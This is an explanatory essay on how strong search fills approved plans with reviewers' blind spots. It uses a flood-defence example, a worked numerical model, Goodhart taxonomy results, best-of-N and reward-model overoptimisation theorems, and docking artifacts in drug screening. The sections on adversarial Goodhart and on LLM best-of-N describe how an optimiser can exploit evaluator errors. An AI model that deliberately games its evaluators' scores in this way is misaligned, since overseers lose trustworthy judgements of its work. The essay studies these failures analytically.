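# Why strong search can fill approved plans with reviewers' blind spots

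## The planner, the reviewers and four ways approval can mislead

In plan review, one party proposes plans, another judges them before anything happens, and a third carries out the approved plan. Building authorities and grant committees have long worked this way. AI systems can now draft thousands of plans, and some researchers want to include them in the same arrangement. In Drexler's *The Open Agency Model*, generative models (systems that produce many different outputs from one prompt) propose plans, most of which are discarded. Separate critics help people compare the plans, and other agents carry out the chosen one in steps, within a budget and a schedule. Drexler expects separating these roles to make imperfect systems safer to use, though one large model could in principle fill several of them.

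Reviewers judge a plan from its description, because there are no results yet. G is the plan's outcome quality, meaning how good its results would be if someone carried it out, and M is its approval score, meaning how good the reviewers judge it to be beforehand. The difference X = M − G is reviewer error. A planner that searches for high M will find it, but whether G rises too depends on X. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, remarked that statistical regularities tend to break down once somebody uses them for control. "Goodhart's law" now refers more generally to the failure of measures when people use them for selection or control.

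In this invented example, a coastal city wants protection from storm surges. Its review panel has judged a few hundred ordinary flood-defence projects: embankments a few kilometres long, sluices and single pumping stations. A planning system now produces candidate schemes for the whole coastline. The panel scores them, with AI assistants checking the calculations, and a contractor's systems will build the winning scheme.

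### What the panel has learned to judge

Reviewers are calibrated on a kind of plan when they have compared enough of their past scores with results to know how the two relate. On ordinary embankments, the panel's errors average close to zero, and its members know roughly how large a single error tends to be. The calibrated range is all the kinds of plan on which the reviewers are calibrated.

Kahneman and Klein, psychologists from opposing camps in the study of expert intuition, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to offer valid cues and long practice in it with quick, clear feedback. Experienced fire commanders can notice that a house is likely to collapse, but they have had no opportunity to learn how a skyscraper behaves when the heat shielding of its structural supports is damaged. Kahneman and Klein use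 the term fractionated expertise for professionals being skilled at some of their tasks but not others. Auditors who are good with accounts receivable may do much worse with signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Both the professionals and the people watching them find it hard to tell where the skill stops. Confidence is a poor guide because it often depends on how consistent the information is rather than how good it is.

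Klein's side of the collaboration is partly reassuring for the panel. Engineers and forecasters, who get clear feedback and face direct consequences for error, often decline questions outside their competence, and part of expertise is noticing when a case is odd. But experts notice this from the case's visible features, so the panel will not notice anything odd about a scheme that looks routine and departs from experience only in something they never examine.

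Reviewers' feedback also depends on which plans they approve. *The Selective Labels Problem* describes this difficulty in bail decisions. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for a hearing only if a judge released that defendant, so the known outcomes are not a random sample. The flood panel likewise never sees how the embankments it rejected would have performed, and even the approved ones may stand for thirty years without facing the surge they were built to withstand. The panel therefore gets good feedback on cost, seepage and ordinary winter storms, but little on how embankments perform in such a surge, which matters most.

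### How search reaches unusual plans

Search strength is how hard the planner selects for approval. The simplest measure is the number of candidate plans from which the planner picks the highest-scoring one. These candidates come from a base distribution, which is the mix of plans a generator produces before any selection.

Suppose that one candidate plan in 100 is unusual, meaning outside the calibrated range, and the rest are ordinary. Both kinds score 50 on average, but the standard deviation is 10 for ordinary plans and 20 for unusual ones, because unusual plans differ more in real merit and the panel makes larger errors on them. If the scores of each kind follow a normal distribution, about one candidate in 40 scores above 70, and one in 15 of those is unusual. About one in 500 scores above 80, and a third of those are unusual. About one in 3,900 scores above 90, and nearly nine in ten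 of those are unusual.

The planner had no instruction to be original. It kept the highest scores, and ordinary plans run out sooner on the way up.

An unusual plan can still be good. Part of the wider spread is real merit, and a panel that rejected everything unfamiliar would lose some of the best schemes for the coast along with the worst. But the panel can no longer tell from a score of 90 whether an unusual plan is good or bad. Some of these plans will be blind-spot exploits, which are bad plans that score high because of something reviewers fail to see or weigh. Their share of the approved plans can grow with search strength by the same arithmetic.

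### Regressional Goodhart: the lucky overestimate

Garrabrant's post *Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguished four ways a measure can fail under selection, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defined them more formally. The paper considers a set of possible states s, each with a true value G(s) and a measured value M(s). A "regulator" who can see only M admits the states for which M(s) is at least some threshold c. Here the states are plans, the regulator is the city acting through its panel, and stronger search corresponds to a higher c. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimising M causes the statistical relation between M and G to collapse.

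Regressional Goodhart can arise from ordinary random error. In its simple model, a plan's score M is its quality G plus normally distributed noise that is independent of G. A plan with a very high M probably has a high G, and probably also has noise that raised its score.

Suppose the panel compares only ordinary embankments, on which it is well calibrated, and that half the variance in its scores comes from real differences between plans and half from error. If the average score is 50, an embankment that scores 80 has an expected outcome quality of 65, because half of its 30-point lead is expected to be error. The city will be disappointed if it expects 80, but it should still build that embankment rather than one that scored 70, which has an expected quality of only 60. Garrabrant calls this the most benign of the four effects and the hardest to avoid, because it appears whenever the measure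 and the goal differ at all.

A panel with good records can correct for inflated high scores by pulling them back towards the average, as a Bayesian estimate does. Usually this changes the forecast but not the choice. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give a case in which it could change both. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1 and every score is off by exactly 10 points, up or down at even odds. The scores fall into two clumps, and a plan that scores −8 (quality 2) is better than a plan that scores 10 (quality 0). Anyone who knows this pattern of errors can remove nearly all of the noise. The panel knows the pattern for embankments but not for schemes unlike any it has seen.

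### Extremal Goodhart: a scheme of a new size

In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches a region where the known relation between score and quality no longer holds. The highest-scoring scheme for the city is now a 40-kilometre barrier, and the panel has never judged one longer than five kilometres. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways the panel's judgement can fail.

One way approval can mislead is model insufficiency. The reviewers use a simplified rule that is nearly right for familiar cases but wrong for more extreme ones, even though the underlying relation is the same throughout. For example, a panel might credit a barrier with 2 points of benefit per kilometre, while the true benefit of L kilometres is 2L − 0.02L², because each added stretch brings gates and joints that must all work on the same night. At 5 kilometres, the rule gives 10 points and the true benefit is 9.5, a gap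 too small to notice among the panel's ordinary errors, which are typically about 7 points. At 40 kilometres, the rule gives 80 points and the true benefit is 48. Beyond 50 kilometres, each added kilometre reduces the true benefit while the credited benefit keeps rising. The same failure occurs in statistics when someone fits a straight line to a curve whose bend is too slight to show in the data.

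The other is a change in regime, where the relation between M and G differs from one region to another. In the simple model, G = M + x when M is at most some value a, and G = M + y when M is above it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, an instrument may read systematically low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance, and the relation between wind speed and height changes above the atmospheric boundary layer. For the city, suppose that every scheme scoring above 85 closes off the bay and that no lower-scoring scheme does. Closing the bay alters the tides and traps river water behind the gates. The panel's formula is accurate for every project on open coast (x = 0), but its scores for schemes that close the bay are 40 points too high (y = −40).

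The distinction affects what more experience could teach. Enough precise measurements of short barriers would eventually reveal the bend in the curve, but open-coast projects, however many there were, would not show what happens to an enclosed bay.

Garrabrant also gives a geometric example in which more search first improves outcomes and then worsens them. Plans are points scattered inside a disc, with approval score on one axis and outcome quality on the other, both measured from their averages. Score and quality are positively correlated in the middle of the disc, so a planner that draws a few points and takes the one with the highest score will usually get better quality than a random draw would give. With an enormous number of draws, the planner ends up at the far edge of the disc, where the score is at its maximum but quality is only average. There, the limits on which plans are possible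 determine the choice, and the correlation no longer matters.

Demski and Garrabrant find this mechanism especially worrying because it may not show up under weak search. A city that tested its procedure on the best of 20 candidates could find nothing wrong and then fail with the best of 20,000. In principle, a careful enough prior (a probability distribution over what might go wrong) would guard against this. But they doubt that anyone could trust a prior to catch the faults in proposals optimised to score well under it, and they think human judgement would do no better.

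### Causal Goodhart: the outward signs of careful work

So far the planner has only chosen among plans. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the score, or on something that affects it, and raises the score without raising the quality it used to indicate.

For years the flood panel has given credit for thick technical appendices, with soil borings, tide records and sensitivity tests. It was right to, because teams produced them when they had surveyed the ground, and those teams designed better embankments. Now the planning system can easily write a polished appendix for every scheme, so scores rise even though the embankments are no better than before.

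Manheim and Garrabrant classify these interventions by where they act. The appendix is an intermediary between careful design and a high score, and the planner sets it directly. Metric manipulation is cruder, as when a clerk alters the score sheet. Intervening on a shared cause may do good. If the city pays for an excellent ground survey for every bidder, plans and scores may both improve. But the remaining differences in score come from other things, including errors, so they are a less useful guide to choosing between bidders.

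Something close to the appendix case has recently happened with written applications for work. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied proposals for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before large language models (LLMs) spread, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation better to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. Employers had reason to value tailoring because it predicted effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job successfully. After LLMs spread, tailoring no longer predicted completion among the workers hired. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones came from workers who had put in less effort.

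Employers became much less willing to pay for tailoring. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% after a cover-letter tool arrived. The drop was immediate and larger among experienced employers, so some of them seem to have discounted the letters without waiting for a run of bad hires. They relied on work histories instead. A flood panel that discounts appendices in the same way protects itself from the inflated scores, but it also loses a cue that used to be useful.

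Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints and measured the complexity of the writing by sentence length and syllables per word. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue for papers without detectable LLM help, but a worse chance for LLM-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for the 7,243 submissions to a large machine-learning conference. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to have identified a cause. Authors chose whether to use LLMs, and the detection method relied on abstracts and misses heavily edited text. The measure of quality was also based on reviewers' verdicts. The study therefore supports the claim that a surface cue no longer matches experts' fuller judgement, but it does not show that the cue has stopped predicting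 results.

### Adversarial Goodhart: a planner with another aim

In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with a different goal exploits others' use of the score to select. Suppose a property developer supplies the city's planning system and has built it to open up as much new building land as possible. The panel tends to overlook how much harm a breach would do once people live behind the wall. The system can choose to submit only schemes that open a lot of land and score higher because the panel overlooks this harm.

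In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of the case, the panel selects on M = G + X, as before. The agent has its own goal A and picks plans for which the product A × X is large. This works because the panel approves plans with high M, and among those X tends to be positive, so a large product tends to mean a large A. Over all possible plans, with X negative as often as positive, the product would be a useless guide to A. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this case with Campbell's law, which holds that the more a social indicator counts in decisions, the more people will corrupt it.

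The city can also create the problem itself by paying the supplier a bonus for each approved scheme. The supplier's goal then becomes A + M, so even a firm with no aims of its own for the coast has a reason to look for whatever raises scores. This is a cobra effect, named after the story (possibly a legend) that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The supplier may change something in the world that the panel had assumed was fixed, or search harder for plans that the panel overrates.

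This category is the least clearly defined of the four, and *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* criticises it as too broad. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the mechanisms tend to appear in a rough order as optimisation grows stronger, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. They offer this as a rule of thumb and don't test it.

### Exploits without a deceiver

Three of the four mechanisms can operate without an adversary. Manheim's *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* treats all three as mistakes, either of optimising too far or of misunderstanding causes. Plans that exploit reviewers' blind spots can also arise by mistake, without any intent to deceive.

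A generator that has no aims and combines standard components at random may produce some schemes that run every pumping station in the city off one electrical substation. If that substation floods, every pump in the city stops. The panel sees that these schemes cost less, but it does not check the power supply, because its earlier projects had only one pumping station each and the question never came up. The schemes therefore score slightly higher than otherwise identical ones with separate supplies, and they make up a larger share of the top of the ranking than of the generator's output.

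## A worked model of search strength and bad approvals

A small model with invented numbers shows how far exploits like the substation schemes can rise as search grows stronger. A generator draws plans independently from a fixed base distribution, and almost all of them are ordinary. The ordinary plans' outcome quality G is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The panel's score is M = G + X, where the reviewer error X has the same distribution as G and is independent of it. The correlation between score and quality is therefore 1/√2, or about 0.71.

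One plan in 100,000 is a blind-spot exploit with a score of 8 and a quality of −5, so the panel overrates it by 13 points. Only about one ordinary plan in 130 million scores 8 or more, so an exploit outscores nearly all of them.

### The best of n plans

Quality accounts for half the variance in ordinary plans' scores, so an ordinary plan that scores M has an expected quality of M/2. Let e(n) be the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The best score among n ordinary plans then averages √2·e(n), and the plan with that score has an expected quality of e(n)/√2. For n = 1,000, e(n) is 3.24, so the best score averages 4.6 and the expected quality is 2.3.

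A batch of n plans contains at least one exploit with probability q = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p = 0.00001. An exploit in the batch almost always wins, so the winner's expected quality is very nearly (1 − q)·e(n)/√2 − 5q. The figures in the table also account for the chance that an ordinary plan beats every exploit, which reaches 0.8% at a million candidates.

| Candidates (n) | Winner's quality, no exploits | Winner's quality, with exploits | Winner's score, with exploits | Chance that the winner is an exploit |
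|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 3.1 | −2.0 | 7.3 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | −4.9 | 8.0 | 99% |

Up to 1,000 candidates, the exploits hardly matter. Expected quality peaks at about 2.3 with between 2,000 and 3,000 candidates. At about 47,000, the city would do equally well by picking a plan at random, and beyond that it would do better that way. The winner's average score rises in every row of the table.

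Without exploits, each tenfold increase in search adds less to the winning score than the one before (1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and then 0.7 points). With exploits, going from 10,000 to 100,000 candidates adds 1.6 points. A city that expected diminishing returns could treat this jump as a warning of exploits, though it might also mistake it for a breakthrough.

Of the model's invented numbers, the exploits' score affects these results most. Strong search is dangerous in this model because the exploits, which score 8, outscore almost every good plan. If they scored 5, good ordinary plans would overtake them as search grew, and the chance of an exploit winning would stay below 2% at every n. Making the exploits 100 times rarer would only delay the peak, to a little under 200,000 candidates. Giving them a quality of 0 instead of −5 would make strong search useless but not harmful, since expected quality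 would fall only to that of an average plan.

### Enrichment above an approval threshold

A city that funds many projects may approve every plan that scores at least some threshold t. Bayes' rule then gives the share of exploits among the approved plans:

share(t) = p·E(t) / [p·E(t) + (1 − p)·F(t)]

Here p is the exploits' share of the base distribution, E(t) is the probability that an exploit scores at least t, and F(t) is the same probability for an ordinary plan. In this model E(t) is 1 for every threshold up to 8, while F(t) shrinks quickly as t rises. At a threshold of 6, F(t) is 0.00001105, so the exploits' share of plans scoring at least 6 is 0.00001 / 0.00002105, or 47.5%.

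| Threshold | Ordinary plans that pass | Exploits among approved plans | Average quality of approved plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 59 | 0.06% | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1 in 430 | 0.4% | 2.2 |
| 5 | 1 in 4,900 | 4.7% | 2.3 |
| 6 | 1 in 91,000 | 47.5% | −0.7 |
| 7 | 1 in 2.7 million | 96% | −4.7 |

The panel passes every exploit at each of these thresholds, but fewer ordinary plans pass as the threshold rises, so exploits make up a larger share of approvals. Enrichment is about 59-fold at a threshold of 3 and about 96,000-fold at 7. A city that reacted to one bad project by raising the threshold from 5 to 6 would lower the average quality of the plans it approves from 2.3 to −0.7.

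Enrichment depends on the ratio E(t)/F(t). If exploits scored like ordinary plans, the ratio would be 1 and a higher bar would leave their share unchanged. Researchers have measured enrichment of this kind in computer searches for new drugs. Quantilization limits enrichment by picking at random from the top-scoring fraction of plans. A random pick from the top 1% can make exploits at most 100 times as common as in the base distribution.

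Adding reviewers can make the problem worse. Suppose ten reviewers score each plan. Their errors on ordinary plans are independent, but all ten overlook the shared substation. Averaging their scores cuts the variance of those errors from 1 to 0.1, so many fewer ordinary plans reach a threshold of 5 by luck. The exploits still score 8, so their share of the plans approved at that threshold rises from 4.7% to 91%.

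### What 500 finished projects can reveal

Suppose the city has carried out 500 plans drawn at random from the base distribution and measured how each one performed. The probability that any of them was an exploit is 1 − 0.99999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.5%. The city would very likely find that errors average about zero and that the correlation is near 0.71, and both findings are accurate for ordinary plans. Even records of every plan the generator could produce would look almost the same, because the exploits lower the overall correlation only from 0.7071 to 0.7066.

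A clean record is also weak evidence that exploits are rare. If exploits made up a share r of all plans, the chance of seeing none in 500 would be (1 − r)⁵⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when r is about 0.6%. At 95% confidence, 500 clean results therefore rule out only rates above about 0.6%, which is 600 times the true rate. At a rate of 0.6%, the best of 1,000 plans would be an exploit more than 99% of the time. To lower the bound to one in 100,000, the city would need about 300,000 finished plans with no exploits.

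The scores in the records are also far lower than the ones that matter. The highest score among 500 ordinary plans averages about 4.3. A line fitted to those records forecasts a quality of 4 for a plan that scores 8, but a plan with that score almost always has a quality of −5. Pulling high scores back towards the average works well for embankments but doesn't help here, because the exploit still has the highest forecast.

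The city would learn more from records of high-scoring plans. Among 500 finished plans that had each scored at least 3, the chance of finding an exploit is about 26%. Among 500 that had each scored at least 5, the city should expect 23 exploits, each one a failed flood defence. But it would have to generate more than two million plans to find those 500.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this limit for best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and a learned scoring model picks one. Suppose quality lies within a bounded range, and two scoring models show the same relation between rank and expected quality except in the top fraction δ of scores. The expected quality of their winners can then differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ times the width of the range, which is never more than Nδ times the width. A defect confined to the top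 1 in 100,000 scores therefore has little effect on the winner's expected quality until N approaches 100,000. So testing a finite pool of candidates cannot certify a search larger than the pool.

### A limit on which plans are possible

Strong search can also lower quality without any separate group of exploits, as in Garrabrant's disc of plans. Dividing the scores of this model's ordinary plans by √2 gives both axes a variance of 1, and discarding the plans outside a circle of radius 4 then produces a similar disc. This removes fewer than three plans in a thousand, so the correlation in the middle barely changes.

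Before the cut, expected quality is 0.71 times the rescaled score, so a plan that scores 3.9 has an expected quality of 2.8. After the cut, a plan with that score can have a quality of at most √(16 − 3.9²), or about 0.9, and a plan that scores 4 must have a quality of 0. Near the edge, the circle makes reviewer error depend on quality. Without the circle, the reversal disappears and more search always helps.

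### Independent errors with light and heavy tails

General results on this subject depend on the tail of reviewer error, meaning how quickly overestimates become rarer as they get larger. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 post, considers errors that are independent of quality and models selection as keeping only plans with M ≥ t, as t increases.

If error is normally distributed, its probability falls rapidly as it gets larger. An error above 4 standard deviations has less than a 1% chance of exceeding 5. A very high score therefore most likely comes from a combination of high quality and a lucky error. If error has a heavy tail, the probability falls much more slowly. For example, if the probability of an error above x falls as 1/x³, an error above 4 exceeds 5 just over half the time, and an error above 40 exceeds 50 just as often. When quality has a lighter tail than error, a huge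 score most likely comes from a huge error on a plan of no special quality.

The post states that if error has a lighter tail than an exponential distribution, as normal and bounded errors do, and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of the selected plans rises without limit as t rises. Log-normal and power-law errors are instead subexponential, a condition slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed. If error is subexponential and quality's tail is lighter than the error's by more than a linear factor, expected quality eventually returns to that of an unselected plan as t rises. The post calls this outcome catastrophic because all the selection has gone into finding errors.

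As long as error is independent of quality, expected quality can't fall below that average. If the error is fixed at some value x, approving only plans with M > t means approving only plans with G > t − x, and discarding the lower values of G can't reduce its average. Since this holds for every x, it holds overall. Independent errors can remove all the benefit of searching, but they can't produce the −4.9 in the table. The exploits produce it because their large positive errors always come with low quality.

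Gui and colleagues give sharper results for the case where quality has an upper and a lower limit. Under independent normal error, the quality of the best of N approaches the maximum as N grows. Under Laplace error, whose tail is exactly exponential, expected quality levels off between the average and the maximum. Under heavier tails, it falls back to the average. They also simulated Student-t errors, a family with adjustable tails. With the heaviest tails, quality began to fall before N reached 512. With 30 degrees of freedom, where the error looks almost normal, quality was still rising at 512, although by the theorem it must eventually fall.

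The same tails matter when training changes the generator itself. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a penalty commonly used to keep a language model close to its original version can fail when the error is heavy-tailed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that best-of-n selection avoids the severe form of this failure for a class of tails that excludes power laws.

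### Weak and strong versions of the law

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study how the correlation between score and quality among the top fraction α of scores changes as α shrinks. They call it a weak Goodhart's law when the correlation goes to zero, making further selection useless, and a strong Goodhart's law when it becomes negative, making further selection harmful. They assume that error is independent of quality, except in one worst-case theorem.

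When quality and error are both normally distributed, the correlation between score and quality approaches zero, but very slowly. Among the model's ordinary plans, it falls from 0.71 overall to 0.30 in the top 1% and 0.22 in the top 0.01%. Expected quality keeps rising throughout, so a low correlation among finalists is no reason by itself to stop searching. The correlation is low partly because the finalists have similar scores.

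Power-law errors are more damaging. El-Mhamdi and Hoang take quality to be uniform between 0 and 1 and let the density of the error fall as x^(−β), with β above 3. As selection gets stronger, expected quality rises at first and then falls back to its unselected average. During the fall, score and quality are negatively correlated among the top plans, because a weak plan needs a larger error to clear the bar, and under a power law, larger errors also tend to overshoot by more. A plan of quality g that clears a high bar m overshoots it by (m − g)/(β − 2) on average. With β = 3.5 and a bar of 3, plans of quality 0 overshoot by an average of 2 points and plans of quality 1 by only 1.3.

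They derive a rough limit on selectivity from this. When errors have thick tails, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation across all plans. A correlation of 0.9 would justify selecting only about the top half, and 0.99 the top 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The worked model's correlation of 0.71 would justify no selection. However, selection of any strength helps among the model's ordinary plans, because their errors are normally distributed.

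The limit also depends on the tail of quality. When quality and error both follow power laws and quality has the heavier tail, the correlation among top plans approaches 1 and strong selection works very well. Even when error has the heavier tail, the harm can start late. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, it began only at around the top 1 in 4 million, whereas the rough limit would have stopped the search at about 1 in 256. If a few flood schemes are far better than the rest, the city could lose a great deal by following a rule designed for bounded quality.

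### When errors depend on quality

Even normally distributed errors can lead to bad approvals if bad plans are harder to judge. Suppose half of all plans have quality 1 and a normal error with a standard deviation of 1, while the other half have quality −1 and a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The panel is unbiased on both kinds. At an approval threshold of 1, good plans outnumber bad ones among the approved by about three to one. At 3, the numbers are equal, because a plan of either kind needs an error of at least two standard deviations to pass. At 5, bad plans outnumber good ones by about 43 to one.

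Gui and colleagues prove that if the error is normally distributed and its variance is greatest at one particular quality level, the highest-scoring of N plans converges to that quality as N grows, however low it is. In some of their simulations, the selected plan was worse than one picked at random. One scoring model that failed this way still ranked pairs of answers correctly 83% of the time, so an ordinary accuracy test would have made it look reliable.

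*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* poses a harsher puzzle, which is to find an evaluator who is unbiased at every level of quality but whose approved plans still become arbitrarily bad. In one solution, reviewers judge every good plan perfectly but are equally likely to overrate or underrate a plan of negative quality g by g² − g. An overrated plan scores g², so a plan of quality −3 scores 9 when overrated. If quality is symmetric around 0 and large values of either sign become exponentially rare, a score above 9 is about 200 times as likely to come from a plan worse than −3 as from one better than 9, and this ratio grows as the threshold rises.

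In that example, the variance of the errors grows without bound as plans get worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst-case theorem doesn't require that. They construct errors with zero mean and the same variance at every quality level, but slightly heavier tails for worse plans. Expected quality still goes to minus infinity under selection. A panel could therefore check that its errors average zero and have the same typical size on poor plans as on good ones, and still be exposed to this failure.

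In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) work out two cases without assuming that quality and error are independent. In one, quality and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. When the threshold m is high, the expected quality of approved plans is about m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). They assume that quality varies more than error (a > b), which keeps a + c positive, so expected quality rises with the threshold whatever the covariance. They call this case benign because the correlation among the top plans vanishes while quality keeps growing.

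If error varied more than quality, a + c could be negative, and selecting for high scores would do harm. But a + c is also the covariance between score and quality across all plans, so higher scores would go with lower quality on ordinary projects too, and a modest set of records would reveal it. When quality and error are jointly normal, a failure can't appear only among the highest scores, because the same straight line relates score to expected quality everywhere.

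The other case has no such protection. Quality follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 and minimum 0, and errors have a power-law tail in which the largest errors belong to the worst plans. As the threshold m rises, expected quality falls towards the minimum, roughly as (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error and b now stands for how steeply the tail falls. With η = 1 and m = 10, expected quality is about 0.01 when b is 3 and 0.001 when b is 4. Quality therefore falls faster in this example when the tail is lighter (b is larger). The advice to prefer light-tailed errors assumes that errors are independent of quality, which isn't true here.

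Majka and El-Mhamdi also redefine "strong" to mean that quality falls to its minimum, and "weak" to mean that it merely stays below its maximum. The power-law case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang call strong is therefore weak under these definitions.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a dependent error that they did not design to be extreme. A recommendation algorithm adjusts its suggestions to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The test used to choose among algorithms underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the test score and the true result had a correlation of 0.8. The highest true result was 56,539, but the candidate with the highest test score had a true result of only 986. They present this as suggestive, not as evidence about real recommendation systems. It does show that one wrong assumption in an evaluation can matter little for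 most candidates and still lead search to select one far worse than the best.

### Assumptions that plan review may violate

The assumption most likely to fail in plan review is that a plan's quality is independent of the error in evaluating it. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* makes this point about its own theorem: complicated or heavily optimised plans can have larger effects and are also harder to evaluate, so the spreads of quality and error tend to grow together. Dependence helps when good plans are easier to evaluate, as some may be (a formal proof is one example). It does harm in the case of the shared substation, because the same feature causes both the overestimate and the damage.

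The theorems also assume that search filters a fixed population, as when a planner draws candidates and keeps the best. A planner that learns from the panel's past verdicts breaks this assumption, because each round of learning changes the base distribution and may make exploits more common. In the worked model, p would then rise over time, and a limit on n chosen for the original p would become too high.

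Most of the theorems describe what happens as the threshold or the number of candidates goes to infinity. A real search is finite, so a heavy tail may do no harm at the scale a city can manage. The tail is also hard to estimate from records, because the errors that reveal it are rare. The post applies its model to AI-written research plans that people rate. It advises anyone relying on such ratings to have a reason to think that the errors are light-tailed, that dependence works in their favour, or that training on ratings differs in some important way from selecting on them.

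A fixed scoring scale, such as marks out of 100, doesn't remove the problem. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so squeezing them into a narrower scale without creating ties leaves the choice unchanged. Reviewer error can also be enormous when the score is modest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that if scores have no long upper tail but some outcomes are disastrous, the tail of X = M − G comes mostly from the low values of G. They call this argument speculative, because error and quality are then probably dependent and their main theorems no longer apply. For a flood barrier, the size of the worst errors would then depend more on how much damage a failed barrier could do than on how generously the panel marks.

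## Virtual drug screening: false hits at the top of ever larger libraries

Drug chemists run searches much like the one in the worked model. Many drugs work by binding to a protein, often in a pocket on its surface. In docking, a program tries a molecule in many positions and shapes in the pocket of a three-dimensional model of the protein, and scores the best fit. The score comes from a scoring function, a set of approximate formulas for the forces between the molecule, the protein and the surrounding water. Chemists then make a few dozen or a few hundred of the high-scoring molecules and test in the laboratory whether they bind.

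The scoring function takes the place of the review panel. The docking score is M, the strength of binding in the laboratory is G, and a false hit is a molecule that scores well but doesn't bind. Search strength is the size of the library. Faster computers and larger libraries let researchers screen hundreds of millions or even billions of molecules, as Bender, Gahbauer and colleagues (2021) note in *A practical guide to large-scale docking*.

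Libraries grew because suppliers began to list molecules that nobody had made yet but they could make on request. Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023) report in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* that the number of readily available molecules has risen from 3.5 million to more than 29 billion since 2016. Chemists can make and test only a tiny fraction of these, so they rely on the score for nearly all the selection.

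### Better scores, then false ones

Lyu and colleagues docked 344 million molecules against the D4 dopamine receptor, about 1.3 billion against the sigma-2 receptor and about 1.6 billion against the 5HT2A serotonin receptor. They drew random subsets of increasing size from each full ranking, starting at 100,000 molecules, with 30 draws at each size. They compared the 5,000 best scores in each subset. The scoring function and the source of molecules stayed the same, so only search strength varied.

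Scores improved roughly log-linearly, with each tenfold increase in library size adding about the same amount, and they were still improving at a billion molecules. The single best score rose further above the others as the library grew, much as the winning score in the worked model jumped once exploits began to win. When the chemists examined the molecules responsible, they found that flaws in the scoring function had raised the scores and that none of the molecules fit exceptionally well.

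At the D4 receptor, the false hits were molecules that the program had bent into strained shapes. At the σ2 receptor, the program underestimated the energy needed to pull some molecules out of the surrounding water. At σ2 and 5HT2A, it also used the wrong electric charges for some atoms, and the wrong tautomers. Tautomers are forms of one molecule that differ in where a hydrogen atom sits. The wrong form can seem to fit a pocket that the real molecule would not fit. Once the library docked against σ2 reached 1.3 billion molecules, over 98% of the top 100 had incorrect tautomers.

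Such artifacts almost disappeared below the top 100,000 molecules. The top 1% of that library is 13 million molecules, so a chemist who examined a random sample of the top 1% would have found hardly any.

Lyu and colleagues distinguish these artifacts from ordinary false hits, which score somewhat too well because the formulas are approximate. Ordinary false hits are common and scattered through the ranking, like the lucky embankments in regressional Goodhart, while the artifacts are rare and concentrated at the top, like blind-spot exploits. Chemists call the artifacts "cheating" molecules, although nobody designed them to exploit the program's errors, and a large enough search found them among the molecules already in the library.

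### Why control screens miss the artifacts

Before a large screen, chemists usually check, as a control, that the program ranks known ligands (molecules that bind the protein) above decoys, which have similar physical properties but probably don't bind. For 5HT2A, Lyu and colleagues used 47 known ligands and 2,050 decoys. If one molecule in 100,000 is an artifact, a set of that size has only a 2% chance of containing any.

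They also ran a control with about 1.16 million molecules, which at the same rate would contain about 12 artifacts. But that control checked whether the known ligands still ranked near the top, which a dozen artifacts would barely affect. Stein, Yang and colleagues (2021) warn in *Property-Unmatched Decoys in Docking Benchmarks* that tuning a program to do well on such controls can create false confidence about new screens.

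Chemists can correct a fault once they find it, but the faults differ from one protein to the next. For example, a correction for strained molecules learned from the D4 screen would not have fixed the problem with tautomers at σ2.

To illustrate the effect of scale, Lyu and colleagues assume an artifact rate of 0.001%, which is also the rate of exploits in the worked model. A library of a million molecules then contains 10 artifacts, and a library of a billion contains 10,000. If every artifact outranks every genuine candidate and chemists make the top 100 molecules, 10 of them are artifacts with the smaller library and all 100 are with the larger one. Enrichment, in the worked model's sense, rises from 10,000-fold to 100,000-fold.

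The chemists became more selective, moving from the top 1 in 10,000 molecules to the top 1 in 10 million, because the library grew and their budget did not. Artifacts were no more common in the larger library and did not score any higher. If the chemists could make 100,000 molecules from it, artifacts would again be 10% of them.

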